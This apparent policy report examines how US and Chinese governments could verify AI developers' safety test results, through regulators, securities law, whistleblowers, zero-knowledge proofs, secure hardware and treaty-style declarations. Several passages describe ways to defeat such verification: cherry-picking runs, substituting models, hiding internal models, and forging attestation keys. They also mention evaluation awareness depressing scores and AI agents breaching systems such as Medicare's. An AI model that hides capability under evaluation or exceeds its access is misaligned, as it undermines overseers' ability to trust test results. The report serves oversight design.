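The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand a developer's documents, test the model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk a €60 million fine, enough to deter far more lies than California's penalty.

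On paper, the Commission is the strongest guarantor available to either country. It can investigate all three kinds of failure because the information rule covers both false statements and omissions, and its own tests could expose a weak evaluation. But it must protect the companies' confidential information, so American and Chinese officials would mostly see its conclusions rather than its evidence. It has also had little time to use its powers. A developer that finds the demands too intrusive can keep a model out of Europe, and the Commission never examines models that companies use only in laboratories outside Europe.

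Each rival also has grounds to question the Commission's neutrality. American officials have long complained that European technology rules single out American companies, while Chinese officials know that most EU members are allied with the United States. A finding that went against the Commission's expected loyalties, such as a favorable report on a Chinese model, would be easier to believe.

### Investors and securities law

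Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Under Hong Kong law, investors can claim compensation for losses caused by an untrue statement in a prospectus, the document a company publishes to sell its shares. The people responsible can also face up to three years in prison. After the listing, a false statement that induces people to trade the shares can carry a sentence of up to ten years. These penalties are much harsher than any for a false system card in California.

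The threat matters for safety only when a company makes a specific claim. A statement in Z.ai's prospectus that it values safety would be almost impossible to prove false, whereas a claim that it ran a named virus test before every release could be checked against its records. But a prospectus must contain the information investors need to judge the business, which does not normally include a list of dangerous-capability tests. Lawyers also encourage companies to warn investors of every conceivable risk, because a warning makes it harder to sue. A prospectus may therefore make the business look too risky, whereas a system card may make a model look too safe. Readers can learn little about a company's test results from a warning in its prospectus that users could misuse a model.

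Hong Kong has its own courts and financial regulator, but because it is part of China, an American official may doubt that they would pursue a company Beijing wanted to protect. That official has more reason to trust Alibaba's statements because its shares also trade in New York, where American law punishes false statements to investors. The same law covers Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

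Securities law has also produced a rare example of one rival inspecting the other's auditors. For years, China did not let American inspectors examine the files of accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in the United States. Congress threatened in a 2020 law to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. China agreed to inspections in 2022. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong, and that December the American audit regulator announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

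The two governments could copy this arrangement for AI by letting each side inspect the files of the other's auditors without entering the companies. Such an agreement would be harder to reach, because a file on a model's hacking ability is more sensitive than a company's accounts. China also had a strong reason to accept inspections in 2022, since its companies could otherwise have lost access to American investors. For AI, Washington would have to accept Chinese inspectors in return, and Beijing has no comparable threat to make it do so.

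### Whistleblowers

Most of these guarantors see only what a company shows them, so they depend on employees to reveal what it has hidden. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

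SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A sales engineer who discovers a falsified score would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although companies often use them for red-teaming. The Illinois law will add confidential reporting channels and protection for employees there from 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

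Chinese law gives anyone the right to report cybersecurity violations and unlawful AI services to the authorities, and officials must keep the identities of people who report cybersecurity violations confidential, but these rules were not written for AI laboratories. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek in 2026, so a worried employee's main options may be to tell a manager or the government.

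American companies do not always live up to their policies either. The institute thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company.

In both countries, the law protects employees who report to their own government, not to the rival government. An American official therefore benefits from a Chinese whistleblower's report only if Beijing acts on it publicly, for example by suspending a service, and a Chinese official benefits from an American's report only if it leads to a lawsuit in California. A report that leads to an unpublicized correction may still make the next system card more honest, but the rival government will have no way of knowing.

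## Proving a test result without handing over the model

Auditors, regulators and whistleblowers can vouch for a test only to people who trust them. A developer could instead give a foreign government evidence that the government's own experts can check, as Dong has urged. The developer could use cryptography to show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test without revealing the model's weights.

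The method would mainly help Chinese officials check closed American models. It would add little for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and repeat the test.

### From a fingerprint to a signed score

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint is a short string of characters, computed from the weights by a program called a hash function. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights. Once it is public, the developer cannot pass off a different model as the one it fingerprinted.

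*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing test results with the model's fingerprint and a mathematical proof that this model produced them. A customer who later doubted an answer could challenge the company to prove that it came from the same model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure that uses secure hardware instead of a mathematical proof and keeps both the model and the test questions secret.

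Suppose an American developer wants to show the Chinese government that its closed model answers only 31 of 100 virus questions correctly, below the danger threshold of 50. Using secure hardware, they could proceed as follows. (Real fingerprints are much longer than the four characters used here.)

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights, a41f.
2. The government chooses 100 questions and publishes the fingerprint of the questions and answers, 7c02. Neither side can now change the test. They also agree on a program to ask the questions and mark the replies.
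3. They start the program on a secure machine. The machine creates an encryption key, and its chip signs a record of the key and the software it has loaded. Both sides check this record.
4. The developer encrypts the weights with the key and the government encrypts the questions. Only the secure machine can decrypt them.
5. The machine recalculates both fingerprints, runs the test and signs one statement: model a41f, test 7c02, score 31. The statement goes into a public log.
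6. When the developer later sells access to the model, it runs the service on a similar machine, which signs a record that model a41f is answering. If the developer had substituted another model, the fingerprint would not match.

| Information | Developer | Chinese government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Has them already | Fingerprint only | Fingerprint only |
| Questions and answers | Fingerprint only | Has them already | Fingerprint only |
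| The model's replies in the test | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Score | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Which model customers use later | Knows already | Can check that it is a41f | Can check that it is a41f |

The machine releases only the total score because a malicious test program could otherwise copy the weights into its output. A score from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up more than a trillion bits.

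But hiding the replies also hides mistakes. Japan's AI Safety Institute had to read the logs to discover that its first test of GLM-5.3 was faulty, and neither side could do that here. In the test by Schnabl and colleagues, a model scored 51.4% on a set of general-knowledge questions, or 57.4% if they left out replies that the marking program could not read. The two sides could reduce this problem by having the machine also report how many replies were unreadable or refusals.

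### Securing the run with hardware

The secure machine in the example has a chip that isolates a trusted execution environment from the rest of the computer. The chip encrypts the environment's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. It also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign the record of the software it has loaded. This signed record is called an attestation, and a reader in another country can check its signature against a public key from the manufacturer.

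Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to test Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary graphics chip running the same model processed 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The abstract gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that seems to be the figure for an ordinary processor without the secure environment. With the secure environment, the ratio is about 48. If each of the 100 virus questions took 1,000 tokens, the test would take about 15 hours but cost only $5.80.

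The prototype was slow mainly because it ran the model on general-purpose processors. Nvidia's graphics chips now have their own secure mode. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting the link between processor and graphics chip adds less than 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that the secure mode could not span several graphics chips, which the largest models require. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the links between graphics chips. A reader checks one attestation from the main processor and another from the graphics hardware.

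Some companies already use this technology, though mostly to protect customers' data. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft offers a service with a public policy listing the versions of the model, software and system prompt it may run. A safety test would need the same detail, because a fingerprint of the weights does not cover the filters and instructions around the model. Otherwise, a company could prove that its model refuses dangerous requests and then remove the filter that caused the refusals, and the fingerprint would stay the same.

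### Securing the run with mathematics

The developer can run the test on its own computers and attach to each reply a zero-knowledge proof that the model with the published fingerprint produced that reply. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or having to trust a chip.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer first commits to the weights and to the intermediate numbers in the calculation, so that it cannot change them later. It then has to show that these numbers are consistent with one another. Most of a language model's computation is multiplication and addition, so the developer mainly has to prove that very long sums have the values it claims. For other operations, it shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

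A method called sumcheck proves the claims about sums. In each round the developer sends a short formula and the checker replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. If the sum is false, the developer has to send a wrong formula at some point and hope that the checker's random number does not expose it. Two different formulas whose highest power is *x*³ can agree for at most three values of *x*, so if the checker picks *x* from two billion possible values, a wrong formula survives that round with a probability of at most 3 in 2 billion. Most systems use a hash function to generate the random numbers, so the developer can produce the whole proof alone and publish it.

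These proofs used to be too slow to be practical for large models. In 2024 South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one step of a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. A model takes one step for every token it writes. Xia and colleagues report that a later system, zkLLM, proved one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype, in November 2026. Anthropic built it with researchers at several other institutions and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights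 took 39 minutes, and a single graphics chip could then prove about 110 tokens a second. At that rate, 100 virus questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take 15 minutes to prove, and a reader could check the proofs in under half an hour without a graphics chip.

The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Sable can prove longer texts than FlashProve, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so the system is meant for open-weight models.

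| System | Method | Largest language model | Reported speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | Zero-knowledge proof | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM | Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Secure hardware | 8 billion, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second |
| Nvidia's secure mode | Secure hardware | 70 billion | Almost no added time |
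| FlashProve, 2026 | Zero-knowledge proof | 400 billion | 110 tokens a second; 72 to 94 times the usual computing time |
| Sable, 2026 | Proof that leaks some information | 32 billion | 44 tokens a second; 41 to 50 times the usual computing time |

The researchers used different hardware and security levels, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Secure hardware is far cheaper for running a model in normal service, but a government could probably afford either method for a single safety test.

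Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its test results, but a reader doesn't have to trust the program that creates the proofs, because a sound checker would reject a false proof. FlashProve has a fast checker and a slow one, and the team used Lean, a tool for verifying mathematics, to show that the slow one accepts only the statements it should. The two checkers agreed on every test proof. However, Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean version and the running code all match. The code and specification are public, so Chinese cryptographers could write their own checker.

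### What the proofs cover

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). This is enough for a multiple-choice question about viruses, but far too little for a hacking test in which a model works with tools for hours. Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that such a proof does not show whether information from outside tools is true. Secure hardware suits a hacking test better, since the mock network could run inside the protected environment.

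The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use. Developers normally run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary with the software and hardware. FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a version that uses only whole numbers. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token.

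The difference between a model's whole-number version and its ordinary version may not matter much for a test score. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That gap is smaller than the random noise on a 100-question test. But the difference is a serious problem for the last step of the procedure, in which a customer checks that the tested model is the one answering. An honest company that serves the ordinary version would often fail to prove that its replies came from the tested model. It could serve the whole-number version instead, though Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial products.

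Song proposes checking random parts of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding errors, which would let companies keep their usual software. But under the default settings, a company could get just under half of the computation wrong in every response and still pass. Stricter settings are available but require more resources.

### Distrusted chips and leaked questions

American companies make the secure hardware used in these studies. A Chinese official may suspect that the US government could persuade one of them to sign a false attestation or build in a weakness. An American official would have the same worry about a chip from Huawei.

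Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. The two governments could use one American and one Chinese chip and compare the scores. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a weakness in any one of the chips could leak the weights or the test questions. An American developer would have to load its weights into a Chinese chip that it suspects Beijing can read. The developer might agree if the chip stayed in its own building with no network connection, but then Chinese officials would worry that it had tampered with the machine.

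Tampering is a realistic concern. The *Crypto x AI* survey says that manufacturers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract the keys that Intel machines use for attestation. A developer with such a key could sign any score it chose. Readers can refuse attestations from software versions with known flaws, but this does not help if the attack works on up-to-date machines. Keeping the machine in a room that both governments guard, perhaps in a third country, would be a better defence.

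Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem of distrusted chips, but they expose the test questions to the developer. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) notes that such a system can hide the weights from the checker but not the prompt from the company running the model. If the developer published its model's fingerprint before it saw the questions, it could not use them to change that model's score, but it could still train its next model to get them wrong. The government could prepare 1,000 questions, publish their fingerprint and reveal a random 100 for each test, which would give it ten tests. This would work for homework-level chemistry questions, but a government may not want to give a foreign company its best questions about making pathogens. For those, secure hardware is the better choice despite its weaknesses.

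### What a proven score leaves open

If the hardware or mathematics behind the proof is sound, a developer cannot report a score of 31 when the agreed test produced 64. Such a proof is much stronger evidence of honesty than a matching score on a popular benchmark, because it also works for closed models and secret questions.

But a poor test still gives an unreliable result when it is run securely. South and colleagues write that such evidence is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The machine would sign the score of 31 even if weak elicitation or evaluation awareness had made that score far too low.

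Compression can also weaken a test. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the secure environment, where it scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge questions. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics chip, although that run also differed in how much text the model could process. Their procedure can prove that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two are equally dangerous, so a foreign government should insist on a test of the full version.

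A developer could also run the test ten times and publish only the lowest score, which would still carry a valid signature. The two sides could prevent this by entering every run in the public log before it starts, so a missing result would be obvious. Alternatively, the checker could help choose the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. In Sable, for example, these numbers depend on a value the customer supplies.

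Checks on the public service can also miss a substituted model. If the developer secretly uses another model for 10% of its replies, and the government challenges 20 replies at random, the government has an 88% chance of catching at least one substitution. If the developer does this for only 1% of replies, the chance falls to 18%. These figures assume that an honest developer can prove which model produced its ordinary replies, and that the developer does not recognise the government's accounts.

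The developer also decides which models get a fingerprint. If it has twelve models and submits three, all three proofs can be valid while the government learns nothing about the other nine. Challenging the public service would not reveal them if only the company's own staff use them.

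## From company reports to declarations between governments

A company that chooses which models to submit for testing can leave some out, and a foreign official has no power to make it list them all. The company's own government may have that power. That government could collect the list and the test results, pass them to the rival government and formally declare that they are correct and complete. Governments have decades of experience with such declarations about nuclear and biological weapons.

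### What a government adds by vouching

A government can demand records, question staff and punish a company that lies to it. It also has more to lose from a false declaration than the company does, because a rival government that catches it may doubt its word on trade or missiles too. But a government may have its own reasons to hide a bad result.

In the earlier example of 200 models, a model that passed had a 63% chance of being safe, and auditors who caught 80% of the developers' lies raised this to 83%. A government that found the same lies and corrected them all would also raise it to 83%. If it corrected half of them and covered up the rest, 27 false reports would get through and the chance would be 72%. If it covered up all of them, its signature would add nothing and the chance would stay at 63%.

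A government also cannot vouch for what it does not know. The US federal government reviews models before release only if companies volunteer them, so it could not vouch for the rest. A US declaration of all its companies' incidents on 1 July 2026 would have omitted the Medicare breach of 18 June, because OpenAI itself did not discover the breach until August.

### Three nuclear declarations

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check whether the declaration is correct (the listed material is there in the stated amounts) and complete (the state has no other nuclear material). This is roughly like checking a company's safety report for honesty and completeness. The accuracy of a safety report has no real counterpart here, because laboratories can measure plutonium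 reliably.

In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and sent the samples to laboratories, which worked out when the plutonium had been separated. Separation removes americium from the plutonium. One form of plutonium then turns into americium at a known rate, about 5% after one year and 14% after three, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so the declaration was false. But they could not show how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites where it might have found out. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

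For years, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspections had not covered. A defector helped inspectors work out what to look for, and in June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site that guards would not let the team enter. The earlier inspectors had been right about the declared material, but they had checked only what Iraq chose to list, like an official who repeats only the tests in a company's report.

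South Africa declared its nuclear material in 1991. Two years later President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The declaration had listed the uranium from the bombs but not its earlier use. Officials let inspectors visit the sites they asked to see, interview former staff and compare years of records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained. The figures did not match at first, and the inspectors had to reconstruct much of the plant's output. In 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete, which was about the strongest conclusion possible after more than a decade of enrichment.

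South Africa persuaded IAEA inspectors largely with operating records that staff had kept before anyone expected foreigners to read them. An AI developer's test logs, internal messages and computing records could provide similar evidence. But South Africa had given up its bombs and wanted to prove it, while the United States and China both intend to keep building advanced models. Neither country has been through a full nuclear inspection like South Africa's, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear powers and each chooses which civilian sites to offer to the IAEA.

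### Biological reports that nobody verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have exchanged voluntary annual reports, which now cover high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work. Nobody verifies the reports, and a government that files nothing faces no penalty. In recent years a little over half of the nearly 190 members have filed, up from about four in ten a decade ago.

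The Soviet Union filed reports while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned much of the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it existed in 1992. A government's report can therefore be false, but even a false report can be useful to a rival, because a defector's account of one secret laboratory is enough to show that the report is incomplete.

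In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could make the same argument, and it has some merit. A laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and an AI model can help defenders repair software or help criminals attack it, so an inspector may need to see a lot before finding anything incriminating.

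### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Inspectors can account for nuclear material by checking that the amount that came in, minus the amount that went out, equals the amount that is there. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as a rough measure of what a country needs for one bomb, so it also knows how large a gap matters. Inspectors can't account for AI models this way, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged. An inspector who finds every declared copy in place learns nothing about undeclared ones. There is also no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

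The closest equivalent to nuclear material in AI is probably the computer chip, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Nuclear verification methods such as inventories, satellite images and site visits could help a rival notice a large training run, but not a hidden safety test or a stolen copy of a model on a few servers.

Models also change much faster than stocks of plutonium. SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or about one every two and a half days. An annual report on all of them would be out of date within a week. The two governments could limit declarations to the few most capable models and require an update whenever a developer changed the weights or safeguards in a way that might affect the results.

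Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit private chemical plants in both the United States and China, and companies can protect trade secrets unrelated to the treaty. AI companies may have more valuable secrets, but both countries have long accepted that foreign inspectors can enter a private business.

A bigger difference is the purpose of the declaration. The nuclear treaty forbids most states to have a bomb, so a hidden stock of plutonium breaks the rules. No agreement forbids the United States or China to own a dangerous model. New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026, is a closer precedent in this respect. Each side listed its long-range missiles and bombers twice a year and could make up to 18 inspections a year, until the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine halted the inspections.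 But Washington and Moscow had agreed which weapons to count and how many each could have, while Washington and Beijing have not agreed which models to count. China has also never exchanged such lists of weapons with the United States.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments have started to discuss AI risks, but they do not seem to have discussed declarations of test results. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round of talks in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of wider trade talks.

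Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They also agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence", and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed on the term. Chinese officials continued to call it artificial intelligence.

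China was also slower to confirm the details. On 24 September, the day before the White House announced the agreement, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the hotline. He would not confirm it and suggested asking the department in charge (Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026)). He may have been waiting for the summit. Four days later he called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent said that later rounds could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to groups outside government.

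Bessent came closest to addressing company testing in a speech on 10 November, when he said the two governments expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

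Governments can exchange testing practices without exchanging results. The United States, for example, could explain how CAISI tests hacking ability without revealing how any American model did. This would still be useful, because if American and Chinese testers agreed on settings in advance, they would have fewer innocent discrepancies to argue about, like the one in the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3.

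Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

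The next day, Bessent gave a more specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Without an agreed text, it would be hard to show that either side had broken the agreement.

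United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue. As of early December, neither seems to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether they met or exchanged any testing practices. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each side would accept

Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments should not try to build trust before they cooperate. Cold War rivals verified each other's weapons with seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. In Dong's view, Beijing cannot separate American evaluations of closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them, while Washington gets little reassurance from safety pledges that no outsider has verified. Dong therefore wants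 scientists from both countries and elsewhere to agree on which capabilities to test and what evidence developers should provide before deployment.

Dong is right that rivals can verify things before they trust each other, but the Cold War record is less encouraging about inspections. Satellites and distant seismometers work without the other side's consent. On-site inspections require it, and Washington and Moscow did not agree to extensive inspections of their missiles until 1987, when relations were already improving. Much of the evidence about a closed AI model is inside the company, so verifying it also requires consent to inspections, which took longest to get in the Cold War.

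Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, wants American companies to disclose first. His case is reasonable, because the leading American models are mostly closed and American companies' agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026. But American companies already publish more about their dangerous-capability tests than Chinese companies do. An American official could reply that Chinese developers should be the first to publish test results and American developers the first to give access to their models. If the two governments exchanged declarations on the same day, neither would have to go first.

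Chinese officials tend to talk more about fairness than about verification methods. Guo wants the United Nations to have a central role and describes the dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, accuses the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Beijing could still agree to verification, but it may ask for concessions on chips in return.

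American officials have not said publicly what evidence from China would satisfy them. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a reprinted Epoch Times article, reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But at the Shenzhen summit he also opposed strong regulation of AI. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. An administration that sees the American lead as its main protection may be reluctant to give Chinese testers access to the best American models.

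American analysts have been more specific, though mostly about incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. The American state laws meet only part of the first condition, because companies report to state authorities and each law has its own deadline.

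The choice of threshold would make a large difference. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese health portal what OpenAI's agent did to Medicare's, Triolo's threshold would require the US government to warn China, but Chan's probably would not.

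Other analysts expect little more than conversation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term goal was a discussion of how each country sees the risks. Abiri (2026) wants the talks to go further in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin. He points out that an incident warning comes only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a model.

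### Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

Most published proposals would check how a country trains its models, and only a few would check whether the models passed a test. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints fit that record. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, so that a country could not train models on a hidden supply.

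*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and financial intelligence, need little or no consent from the other side. Others require inspections of data centres, chip factories or AI developers, or new features in the chips. A government could start with the first group, but those methods are the least likely to reveal the results of safety tests.

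Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), consider a rule closer to the Seoul commitments, under which developers could deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks and judging them manageable. The researchers describe six layers of verification, which use security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and evidence from people such as whistleblowers. If one layer failed, the others might still catch a violation. Much of the equipment still needs research before the two governments could use it.

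The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed in Venice in 2024 that national AI safety authorities agree to register models, disclose information about them, report incidents and plan together for emergencies. This is less technical than the hardware schemes and could begin sooner, but at first each authority would largely have to take the other's word.

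| Proposal | What it would verify | What a rival would learn about safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Large training runs | That a model exists and how its developer trained it |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Unauthorised training and data centres | That a country may have undeclared models |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on development and deployment, including evaluation before release | Possibly, that the tests took place as described |
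| Venice statement, 2024 | Little at first, since authorities would exchange information | Whatever the other authority discloses |

None of these proposals solves the problem of tests that understate what a model can do. The training checks would still be valuable alongside a declaration of test results, because they address the declaration's biggest weakness, that a country may leave models out of it.

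### What a minimal declaration would list

A useful first declaration could be short, covering only models above an agreed level of training or ability, whether released or unreleased. For each model, it would give the entries in the table. The second column assumes that the Chinese model's weights are public, and the third assumes that the American model is closed. A closed Chinese model would be just as hard to check as a closed American one.

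| Entry | Can Washington check it today for a Chinese open-weight model? | Can Beijing check it today for an American closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and fingerprint of the weights | Yes, by downloading the model | No |
| Tests run, dates and testers | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Prompts, tools, number of attempts and safeguards | Partly, by repeating the test | Partly, and only with public safeguards on |
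| Score in every run | It can repeat the test, but not count earlier runs | Only where safeguards do not block the test |
| Danger limit and what the developer did about it | It can compare the limit with the score and any release | The same, but often without a score it can confirm |
| Agreed danger areas that the developer has not tested | No, but it can run its own tests | No, and its own tests may fail |
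| Models in internal use | Only from leaks, hacked victims or traces of computing use | Same |
| Serious incidents | Only if it or another victim finds evidence | Same |

An entry for the virus test might list model a41f, 100 questions, two attempts per question with a search engine, outer filters off, scores of 31 and 34 in two runs, a limit of 50, and the decision to release the model. A foreign expert could see at once that the developer had done no extra training to bring out hidden ability. The developer would not have to reveal the questions or the weights.

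The entry for untested areas may be the most useful, even though it contains no results, because it would explain why a company had reported none. If Beijing declared that a developer had not tested a model for biological risks, American officials could run their own test and would have no reason to accuse the developer of hiding a score. They would have good reason to worry if Beijing declared that the developer had run the test but withheld the score.

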